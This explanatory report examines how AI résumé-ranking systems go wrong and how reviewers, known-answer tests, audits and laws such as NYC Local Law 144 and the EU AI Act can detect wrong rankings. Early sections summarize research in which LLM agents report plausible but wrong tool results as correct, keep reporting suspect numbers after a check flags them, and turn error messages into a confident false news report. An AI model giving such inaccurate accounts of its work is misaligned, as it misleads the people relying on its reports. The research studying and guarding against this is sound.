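Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools that six models were using for jobs such as booking travel. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%. The 58.8% figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, though some of those were genuine errors in the test environment. Telling the models to check every result made no difference.

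In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs for the same weakness by sending them plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven accepted at least one mistake and returned a normal-looking answer, and one gave a count 691 times too large. A recruiting database with this flaw might ignore a misspelled payroll filter and report that all 1,000 applicants had run a payroll.

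The researchers then planted such faults in a test system and asked seven models to count records. They also built a simple arithmetic check. The number of applicants with payroll experience plus the number without it must equal the total, so if the database ignores the filter and returns all 1,000 applicants both times, the counts add up to 2,000 and the check fails.

| Response to the planted fault | Wrong answers |
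|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| A second LLM reviews the result without the arithmetic check | 71.7% |
| The agent receives a warning based on the check | 70.1% |
| The agent receives the warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| The software withholds any result that fails the check | 1.7% |

When the second LLM could see the results of the check, it flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agent still reported the suspect number in 77.4% of the flagged runs. Without a check, newer models did only slightly better, and three versions of GPT-5.6 were wrong 70.2% of the time. Withholding bad results usually led to no answer rather than the right one. Dip and colleagues' check would not apply directly to rankings, because a ranking has no sum that must be correct.

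Tests can also pass work with faults they don't measure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 records of agents doing security-related programming and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one in six. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which two fixed rules caught every silent failure the researchers planted. However, the researchers planted these failures by removing the tools whose use the rules checked, and they acknowledge that the result doesn't extend to silent failures in general.

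Evidence from systems in daily use is scarcer. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. In one, error messages ended up in the material an LLM was supposed to summarize, and the LLM turned them into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The assistant had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, and most kept passing throughout. When Wu deliberately broke something to test a new check, he found that 67 of the existing ones had been running empty code for months.

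The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person noticed the problem while reading the assistant's messages. That figure comes from Wu's own classification of failures in his own system, and it excludes failures that tests caught immediately and any not yet found. Wu could also see when a summary looked shallow or a report hadn't arrived. Recruiters lack that advantage because a faulty short list arrives on time and the names on it look plausible.

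## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

When a system shortlists ten of 1,000 applicants, the recruiter sees ten names, each with a score and perhaps a written reason, and can usually open their applications. She doesn't see the other 990, so she can judge the ten but can't tell whether better candidates were left out.

Suppose the reviewer reads all ten applications carefully, decides that only two of the applicants could run a payroll, and rejects the rest. She has done what the employer wants from a human reviewer, but she has learned very little about the software, because two different situations produce a list like hers. The table uses the same bell-curve assumptions as the earlier calculation for the top 1%.

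| | Few suitable applicants, good ranking | Many suitable applicants, weak ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people among the 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Correlation between score and suitability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Suitable people on the short list, on average | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Suitable people rejected unread, on average | 8.1 | 48.1 |

A shortlist can be weak because hardly any applicants could do the job, even though the software works very well, or because the software missed almost everyone worth interviewing. The recruiter sees the same result either way and will probably blame the labor market.

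Even to reject the unsuitable people on the list, a reviewer has to form her own opinion of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. A reviewer who follows a tool that is more accurate than she is will make fewer mistakes, but following it becomes a bias when the recommendation keeps her from checking an application properly and a proper check would have changed her mind.

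In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organizations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

### Choosing between equals

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment so far on how people respond to biased hiring recommendations. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and got usable data from 528. Most were not professional recruiters, though many had some experience of hiring or managing.

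Each participant screened candidates for four jobs, drawn from 16 occupations ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. For each job, they read a description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth résumé described a career in a different occupation. To make the four equal, the researchers had ChatGPT-4o write eight work histories per job, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the closest ratings. The researchers then added names and club memberships that suggested race.

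Anyone who did not pick the fifth candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often white candidates were the majority of those picked.

For the first job, participants saw only résumés. For the other three, in random order, they also saw recommendations prepared by the researchers, not a real AI. Neutral recommendations included one white candidate and one from another group. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers had three language models rank résumés by cosine similarity, then either copied or reversed the rate at which those models favored white candidates. These results cover the eight better-paid occupations.

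| Recommendations | How often they favored white candidates | How often participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, people chose candidates from the two groups about equally often. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They followed it slightly less closely only when the bias was severe. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," Wilson told the university.

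Very little reduced the effect. Before screening, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a race with high or low status. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first can increase the selection of candidates who don't fit common stereotypes by 13%. But the test's effect depended on the status of the job, and none of the follow-up comparisons was statistically significant. There was also no sign that the test changed how people responded to the recommendations. For Asian candidates, the shift came from participants selecting them less often for low-paid jobs.

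Hiring experience made no detectable difference, and a low opinion of the advice protected participants only inconsistently. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, severe bias against white candidates still cut the chance of a mostly white selection for the better-paid jobs by 44.6 percentage points. These results come from an exploratory analysis and still need to be tested. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites earlier research with a similar result, in which even experienced recruiters who had voiced skepticism about AI could accept inconsistent advice from it.

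Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop therefore fall short. The experiment supports this for racial bias. It is weaker evidence about unsuitable candidates, because the four main candidates were equally good and following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. Participants who couldn't choose between two people had no reason to ignore the recommendation. The experiment shows that a recommendation settles close calls, which are common on a short list, but it doesn't show that people would accept an unsuitable candidate, such as an accountant who has never run a payroll.

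The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers included him as an attention check and dropped every trial in which someone chose him, which was 15% of them and reduced the data from 2,300 trials to 1,955. Choosing three of the five candidates at random would have included him 60% of the time, so most participants did notice he was unqualified, with about a minute per résumé. But the software never recommended him, so the experiment didn't include the most relevant test for a faulty ranking, which is whether people notice an unqualified candidate when the software recommends him.

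### Better tools and less effort

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters, each with at least a year's experience, at their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applicants for a software job and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had measured adults' mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were right.

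One group had no tool. The others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75% of the time, 85% of the time or always. Dell'Acqua told these recruiters how accurate their tool was. Recruiters learned whether they had judged correctly after each of the first 12 applicants, and only the remaining 32 applicants counted. The figures below add his estimated effects to the averages of the group without a tool, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

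| Accuracy of the tool | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters' own accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 72% | 20 |
| 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Always right | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 85% tool followed it more often and spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% tool. The difference in time is very unlikely to be due to chance.

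Dell'Acqua explains it with a simple model. A recruiter can either accept the tool's answer or make an effort that costs C and always leads to the right decision. If P is the probability, given the tool's output, that the candidate is good, effort pays only when

C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

Suppose C = 0.10, so checking is worthwhile only if it removes at least a 10% risk of error. If a tool leaves the recruiter 85% sure about a candidate, she checks and gets the answer right. If a better tool leaves her 95% sure, she doesn't check and is wrong 5% of the time. Her decisions are therefore less accurate with the better tool, though she does less work.

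The experiment supports the claim about effort much better than the claim about decisions. Recruiters with the weaker tool were about one percentage point more accurate on yes-or-no decisions, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). They scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Popular accounts have claimed more than Dell'Acqua found. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI decide worse than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's figures don't support the comparison with no AI, because recruiters with the 85% accurate tool did slightly better than those without one.

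Recruiters using the 85% accurate tool were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. In every 100 decisions, their overrides therefore introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. As a rough estimate from the follow rates, if recruiters overrode 26 of every 100 recommendations, about 8 of those overrides corrected one of the tool's 15 errors and about 18 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

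That breakdown is uncertain, because the same arithmetic for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its errors. That is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time on their own. The paper may define following the tool more strictly than simply agreeing with it.

Recruiters given the perfect tool were told it was more than 99% accurate, yet they overrode it about 15% of the time, and every override was a mistake. Those with more HR experience gained 11 percentage points from the perfect tool, while the others gained 17. With the weakest tool, the more experienced recruiters appeared to gain 3 points and the others almost none. Dell'Acqua sees experienced recruiters as more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the tool is often wrong and hurts when it isn't.

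He concludes that the best combination of person and machine may involve a less accurate tool. That conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumption that effort leads to the right answer. He rightly says that the tension would remain if effort only improved accuracy, but a recruiter who is right 72% of the time unaided has little to add to a tool that is right 85% of the time, however hard she tries. For this task, an employer would have done better to let the more accurate tool decide.

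### Overriding the ranking

Employers may not get better hires by encouraging recruiters to disagree with the software more often. The best-known evidence comes from an older kind of tool, a job test that applicants take. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied the introduction of such a test at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. Hired workers stayed about 15% longer once a firm used the test. Managers could still hire someone with a worse result over someone with a better one. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who did this more often ended up with worse hires on average.

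Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers often overrule the test because of bias or poor judgment. If managers usually had good reasons for their exceptions, such as an interview impression that no test could capture, the exceptions should have turned out well. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary for general readers, likewise reports that relying on the scores was better than manager discretion at identifying workers who would stay longer.

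The study measured how long people stayed, which is only a proxy for how well they worked. Someone may stay in a low-paid job because nobody else will hire them. The study also examined a test that contained useful information. A manager loses nothing by ignoring a score based on a two-year-old job description, but he can't tell from the score that the description is that old.

In the field experiment behind *A Brave New World of Hiring*, human recruiters' assessments showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not. Letting a recruiter override the AI therefore helps only if the recruiter makes fewer errors than the AI does.

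Reviewers can do better when the software gives them new information rather than just a verdict. In two experiments reported in *Better Together*, finalists chosen using information from an AI-led interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé-based screening. The study suggests that interview reports may be most useful for early-career technical jobs, where résumés reveal relatively little. Unlike a bare score, an interview report includes things the candidate said, which a recruiter can weigh against the rest of the application.

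### What a reviewer needs to detect an error

An override helps when the reviewer knows something the software lacked or got wrong. Four conditions make that more likely, though researchers have tested some much more than others.

The most obvious way to catch an error is to check the original document. Reviewers of medical residency applications found wrong grades in Cortex because they had the transcripts at hand, and a recruiter who opens the résumé can catch a reason the software made up in the same way. This evidence comes from practice, and none of the experiments above compared reviewers who had the documents with reviewers who didn't. Access alone isn't enough, because Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the full résumés and people still followed the recommendations. Checking the document helps most when it plainly contradicts the software, and doesn't help at all when the applicant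 has lied in it.

A recruiter could also write down her own judgment before seeing the score. This is reasonable because participants showed no clear racial preference when they had no advice, and a recruiter who has already written "no payroll experience" has to explain to herself why the score is high. But these studies didn't test it. Both experiments began with a few decisions made without AI, and the advice that followed was about other candidates. Hiding the scores also hides only part of the software's assessment, because a recruiter knows that anyone on the short list must have scored well.

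The evidence is mixed on whether giving reviewers more time helps. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters' manual searches of a CV database, automated matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer to men and women than the automated ones, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. But fairer lists don't necessarily contain more suitable candidates, and recruiters who deliberate more may differ in other ways. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the group with the 75% tool spent 50% longer on each application than the group with no tool, but was only about three percentage points more accurate. He randomly assigned the tools but not the time spent, so even that small gain may have come from the tool rather than the extra time.

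All three conditions help a recruiter judge the candidates she is shown. To learn whether the ranking is wrong, she also has to see some of the candidates it rejected, and none of these experiments tested that. In the two situations at the start of this section, a random 100 of the 990 rejected applications would contain about one suitable person if the applicants were weak and about five if the ranking was weak. Reading those 100 applications at 31 seconds each would take 52 minutes.

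A recruiter who reads the applications quickly may not be accurate enough to tell the two situations apart. If she is wrong about 28% of applicants, as recruiters without a tool were in Dell'Acqua's experiment, she will approve about 28 of the 100 in the first situation and 30 in the second. Nearly all of those she approves will be unsuitable people she has misjudged. She would need a slower and more reliable check for each person in the sample, such as a short payroll exercise.

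## Tests and audits that can expose a wrong ranking

An employer can test a ranking system by submitting applications whose correct place in the ranking it already knows. A recruiter then doesn't have to work out where each application belongs, as they would when sampling rejected ones. Reporters tested MyInterview this way by answering an English interview question with a German encyclopedia article, which is obviously a bad answer.

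### Applications with a known answer

For the payroll vacancy, someone who knows the job writes a set of test applications and records in advance how the software should handle each one. Some describe people who could clearly do the job. Most describe believable accountants who lack something essential, such as experience of running a payroll. A few, such as a recipe or a blank scan, contain no usable evidence, and the software should not score them. A low score would be better than a high one, but it would still be an error because the software would have treated the document as a valid application.

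The tester submits the test applications through the employer's ordinary web form, because pasting a résumé straight into the model skips the extraction step. She checks whether any unsuitable application scored high enough for the short list, then removes the test applications before the recruiter sees the list.

Comparing the scores of qualified and unqualified test candidates can expose faults at several stages of the pipeline. On the night the software used the two-year-old job description, an accountant with no payroll experience would have received the same score as one who had run a payroll for years. The model that learned to favor large accounting firms would also have failed the test, by scoring a large-firm accountant who had never run a payroll far above a payroll manager from a small business.

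The tester has to be sure of her answers, and Castleman and colleagues offer a rule that avoids most disputes. Let R(c) be the set of candidate c's qualifications that matter for the job. Then c should rank above c′ if

R(c) ⊃ R(c′)

which means that c has everything c′ has and at least one thing more. If the two sets are identical, neither candidate should rank above the other. The rule doesn't cover a choice between an accountant with more payroll experience and one with better software skills, so a test built on it leaves out many of the decisions that recruiters find hard.

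The method draws partly on mutation testing, in which programmers put small faults into a program to see whether its tests detect them. In this case, the planted fault is the missing qualification. An employer can apply the method to its own job descriptions without any hiring records, but Castleman and colleagues warn that a good result is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

### How many test applications are enough

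Suppose the software wrongly gives high scores to a share p of unsuitable applicants. The chance that n test applications reveal at least one such error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 5%, this comes to 58.4, so she needs 59 applications.

| Unsuitable applicants who wrongly score high | Test applications needed | Such people among the 950 unsuitable applicants |
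|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 47.5 |
| 1% | 299 | 9.5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.95 |

After 299 tests without an error, the employer can be fairly confident that the true error rate is no higher than 1%. But 1% of the 950 unsuitable applicants is nine or ten people, almost enough to fill the short list.

Checking 59 test applications at five minutes each would take about five hours, and checking 299 would take about 25 hours. An LLM can draft the applications, though its drafts may be easier to judge than real résumés. The calculation behind the figures 59 and 299 also assumes that the test applications resemble those of the unsuitable people who really apply, and that each is a separate case, so 59 copies of one résumé under different names are closer to one test than to 59.

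A tester who knows where hiring systems tend to fail can find faults sooner. She might include a résumé that leaves the payroll field empty, one that exceeds the length limit, and one with dates in British format. Because she chose these cases for being likely to fail, she can't use their error rate to estimate how often real applicants get a wrong score.

### The same facts in another form

An employer can check whether an applicant's score depends on the layout of the résumé, even if nobody can say how good the applicant is. A tester submits the same application as a one-column PDF, a two-column PDF, a scan and typed entries in the web form. The tester can also change the date format, reorder the sections or have a writing tool polish the prose without adding any claims. Using five versions each of 20 past applications gives 100 submissions, and no expert has to judge the applicants.

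Large differences in score between versions of the same CV would expose the error that credited a shop assistant with eleven years in payroll, or a preference for AI-written text. The tester can then compare the extracted records to locate the fault. If the records differ, extraction caused it, and if they match, the tester should check the scoring step.

A tester should first submit some files twice, because the same file can receive different scores. If the scores for two copies of a file differ by three points, a three-point gap between two layouts is little evidence that layout affects the score.

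An employer testing a hiring system also has to compare results applicant by applicant, because pass rates alone don't show whether different methods, or repeated runs of the same method, select the same people. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared ordinary résumé screening, in which a model makes one judgment, with an exchange between two AI agents, one representing the candidate and the other the employer. Even when the two methods passed similar numbers of applications, they did not pass the same ones, and some applications that passed once did not pass when the researchers ran the same method again.

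Software that gives every applicant 70 would still pass this test perfectly.

### After a change of model or prompt

An employer can save about 300 applications, including the ones whose correct result is already known, and score them again after every change to the model or the prompt. Because a supplier may change its model without notice, scoring them again every week is also worth the small cost.

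Drift detection compares earlier applicants with new ones, so it can't separate a change in the applicants from a change in the software. In a fixed set, the applicants stay the same. This helps with the case in which a new version produces the same spread of scores but their correlation with suitability falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If two versions' scores have correlations r₁ and r₂ with suitability, the correlation between the versions can be at most

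r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

which is 0.94 here. If two runs of an unchanged version normally correlate at 0.99, a fall to 0.94 or lower would stand out in a set of 300.

The fall alone doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse. To find out, the tester can count how many of the known-answer applications each version gets right.

A fixed set can also be too narrow. Weeks of internal tests of Claude Code missed a decline that a broader set of evaluations later revealed. Developers who keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same 300 applications may end up with one that works well only on those. Replacing some of the applications for each test with new ones built from current job descriptions reduces that risk and makes it less likely that the test was in the model's training data.

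### Letting the software decline

A tester can check whether a score is a guess by adding "not enough evidence" to the permitted answers, submitting nonsense and pairs of equally qualified candidates, and counting how often the software gives that answer. When one candidate in a pair is better qualified, the tester should count wrong choices separately from unnecessary refusals to choose, as Castleman and colleagues do. Wrong choices matter more because they can put an unsuitable person on the short list, whereas an unnecessary refusal takes up half a minute of a recruiter's time.

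Some products must pick a winner even when two candidates are equally qualified. The tester can then submit many such pairs, listing each candidate first half the time, and check that both win about equally often. If the candidate listed first usually wins, the software is ranking by listing order.

Somebody has to read the applications that the software leaves unscored, or those applicants are effectively rejected. The employer should also track how often this happens, because if half of all applications go unscored, staff still have to do much of the screening.

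### Interviews with people from low in the ranking

Test applications can't show how many suitable people the software has rejected. To estimate that, the employer has to interview some of the people it rejected. Suppose that for each vacancy it interviews the ten people on the short list and two chosen at random from the 990 ranked below them, without telling the interviewers which group each person came from. With 20 vacancies a year, that adds 40 interviews to the usual 200.

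The results can help show whether top-ranked candidates are weak because the whole pool is weak or because the software ranked a good pool badly, which look alike to a recruiter. If the software misses about 48 suitable people per vacancy, the 40 interviews would turn up two or more of them in nearly 60% of years, compared with only 4% of years if it misses about eight.

Those figures assume that interviewers make no mistakes. If interviewers pass one unsuitable person in ten, they will wrongly pass about four of the 40, so everyone who passes should also do a short payroll exercise.

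The employer can also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where it is more likely to find suitable people, and weight the results:

estimated number missed = sum over bands of (people in the band / people interviewed) × suitable people found

Across 20 vacancies, ranks 11 to 100 contain 1,800 people and the ranks below contain 18,000. Suppose the employer interviews 20 people from each band and finds two suitable people in the upper band and none in the lower. The estimated number of suitable people ranked below the top ten is 1,800 / 20 × 2 = 180, or nine per vacancy. Finding one suitable person in the lower band would have added 900 to the estimate, so one year's estimate can be far off.

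The bonus for unfamiliar applicants in *Hiring as Exploration*, which MIT Sloan calls an "exploration bonus", is a more selective approach. The paper treats hiring as a contextual bandit problem, named after a gambler who knows something about each of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") but not how much they pay. The gambler can exploit a machine that has paid well or explore one that might pay more. With the bonus, an applicant's score becomes

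score = estimated chance of success + α × uncertainty

where α sets how much the employer values learning. Suppose an accountant from a large firm has an estimated chance of 30%, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and an applicant from an army pay office has 24%, with an uncertainty of 10. With α = 1, their scores are 32 and 34, so the army applicant gets the interview. As the company interviews more people from army pay offices, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate moves towards their true success rate.

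The bonus is for uncertainty that interviews can reduce, so it doesn't contradict the advice to pull noisy scores towards the average. The employer knows little about army pay offices because it has few records of people who worked there, and interviewing such people will fix that. Interviewing 100 people who wrote vague résumés won't make the next vague résumé any easier to judge, so a vague résumé deserves no bonus. The bonus also suits an interview better than a job offer, because a disappointing interview wastes only an hour.

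Exploration should waste fewer interviews than random sampling, although the evidence for this is an estimate from past records. An employer that wants to know how many suitable people it rejects still needs a random sample, because the algorithm's picks don't represent the other applicants.

### Scores and later performance

An employer can eventually check whether the scores predict good work, which no test on résumés can do. It has to save each applicant's score when the system produces it, along with the model version and the job description, then compare the scores of the people it hired with their job performance a year later.

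Range restriction makes a good system look poor here, because most hires had top scores. If the score has a correlation of 0.6 with performance among all applicants, the correlation among people from the top 1% is only

0.6u / √(1 − 0.36 + 0.36u²) ≈ 0.23

where u ≈ 0.31 is the spread of scores within the top 1% relative to the spread among all applicants. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.23 from zero, the employer needs about 150 hires, which would take seven and a half years at 20 a year. Hiring some suitable people from low in the ranking would widen the spread of scores and shorten the wait.

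A randomized trial avoids this problem by comparing whole groups of applicants. For the first experiment in *Better Together*, researchers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. Recruiters then chose from the same pool, but only some recruiters saw the interview reports. If the researchers had compared people who took the interview with people who didn't, a better result might only have meant that keener applicants are more willing to answer questions for 30 to 40 minutes.

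A much larger trial also supports automation. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions on 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants who had passed an initial screening to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent told applicants it was an AI and followed the recruiters' interview guide. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

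Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those in the human group (9.73% compared with 8.70%), although the recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

Offers alone would be weak evidence, because recruiters gave higher interview scores to people the AI had interviewed than to those they had interviewed themselves, and may have been more lenient. If so, the extra hires should have been worse, but among people who accepted an offer, those in the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to be there after a month. This comparison is weaker than the main one, since the people who accept offers are no longer a random group. In a revised version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers' productivity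 did not decline.

The interview transcripts suggest a reason. On average, the AI covered more topics and drew out more of the information that predicted offers in human interviews. It also had visible failures, since 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical difficulties. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews, perhaps because they had not conducted them.

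The trial tested software that asks applicants questions, not software that ranks them, so it doesn't show that automated rankings are accurate. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, also cautions that the trial covered only one provider, one labor market and one kind of job, which limits how far the result applies. PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian disclosed that he took an unpaid advisory position there after the study ended.

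Few employers could repeat the trial, because it would need about 12,400 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 8.70% to 9.73%. A large vendor could run a trial of that size, and a buyer can reasonably ask whether it has.

### What a New York bias audit measures

Outside auditors already examine some hiring software, though usually not to find wrong rankings. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that such a tool is in use.

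The audit compares groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity. For each group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most often selected group

The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 payroll applicants are women, as are 40 of the 50 suitable ones, perhaps because the employer advertised through a payroll association whose members are mostly women. The table shows averages over many such vacancies.

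| | Random ranking | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Women on the short list | 6 of 600 (1.0%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |
| Men on the short list | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 2 of 400 (0.5%) |
| Impact ratio for men | 1.00 | 0.375 |
| Suitable people on the short list | 0.5 | 10 |

The random ranking gets an ideal result in the audit even though it selects almost nobody who can do the job, while the perfect ranking gets a ratio that would raise legal concerns. If suitable people made up the same share of both groups, both rankings would score 1.00, so the audit wouldn't show which was better.

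For tools that give scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Random scores would put half of each group above the median, on average, so equal shares don't show that a tool ranks suitable candidates highly. The comparison also reveals little about the top 1%, the only people the payroll recruiter sees.

The audit is still useful because it checks for unequal treatment, which a test that uses the same name on every résumé would miss. A ratio of 0.375 needs an explanation, even if the reason turns out to be legitimate. But a good ratio isn't evidence that the system ranks candidates correctly.

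Even as a check on bias, the law has had limited force. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which cites poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one among the same companies. The department promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) reports that the department has investigated proactively since January 2026 and issued its first fines, but doesn't name any employer that paid one.

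Other American rules also focus on discrimination. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, require employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibit its discriminatory use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating whether a ranking is right. It classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and puts duties on its provider and the employer that uses it.

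The Act requires the provider to give the system an "appropriate" level of accuracy, test it against measures chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. It doesn't set a figure or say what the software should predict. A provider could therefore declare that its model ranks 87% of candidate pairs correctly, as judged against past interview decisions. The Act also requires the measures to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator might object to this one, but only after someone noticed how the 87% was calculated.

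The system must also record events automatically while it runs. A log could have shown that the software used a saved job description on the night the connection dropped, if the developers had chosen to record that. Providers and employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer that wants to compare scores with performance after a year needs to keep its records longer, within the limits of data protection law.

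After the sale, the provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life. Employers must monitor the system according to its instructions and report serious problems to the provider. Rerunning a fixed set of applications or interviewing some low-ranked candidates would be sensible ways to meet these duties, but the Act doesn't require either.

These duties won't apply to hiring systems until December 2, 2027. The EU originally planned to start them on August 2, 2026, but delayed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in the National Law Review, reports that the law entered into force on July 27, 2026.

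### Two lawsuits by rejected applicants

American courts could force vendors to reveal more about how their software ranks people. Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of HR software, in 2023. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, he said that its system had rejected him between 80 and 100 times and discriminated against him as a Black man over 40 with disabilities. The court decided that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer's "agent" because, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

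Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the latest order, dated June 22, 2026, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Judge Rita Lin let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, so the law may protect applicants who live and apply elsewhere. She also allowed another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, to claim that such tools can treat medical leave as a sign of poor health. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission, and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for its own hiring.

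The order settles what the plaintiffs may argue, and doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. Workday told ITPro that the claims are false, that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that they look "only at job qualifications". Hughes says she was told in some rejections that she didn't meet a job's minimum requirements when she did. If she is right, the software was wrong about her whether or not it was unfair to a group, and the cause might be as ordinary as a misread date.

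In the second lawsuit, which concerns secrecy, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which sells software that assesses applicants, in a California state court in January 2026. In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, they argue that Eightfold compiles reports on applicants and must therefore follow the rules for companies that sell background and credit reports. A commentary in the National Law Review points out that they don't accuse the algorithm of bias. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists the case under a federal docket number, so it has since moved to federal court.

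In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act doesn't cover software that analyzes information applicants provide for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In July, it added that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). Mills still treated the question as open in an article of October 1, 2026.

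If Kistler and Bhaumik win, applicants could gain a right to see and correct the data behind their scores. That would help an applicant whose payroll experience the software had missed. It would do little about a shop assistant whom the software had wrongly credited with eleven years in payroll, because he has no reason to complain.

Lawsuits seldom concern people who ranked too high. If the top ten applicants get interviews, an unsuitable applicant in third place isn't harmed, and the suitable applicant in eleventh can't see who took her place. Even if she could, American law generally lets an employer reject the better candidate by honest mistake, as long as it doesn't discriminate on a prohibited ground.

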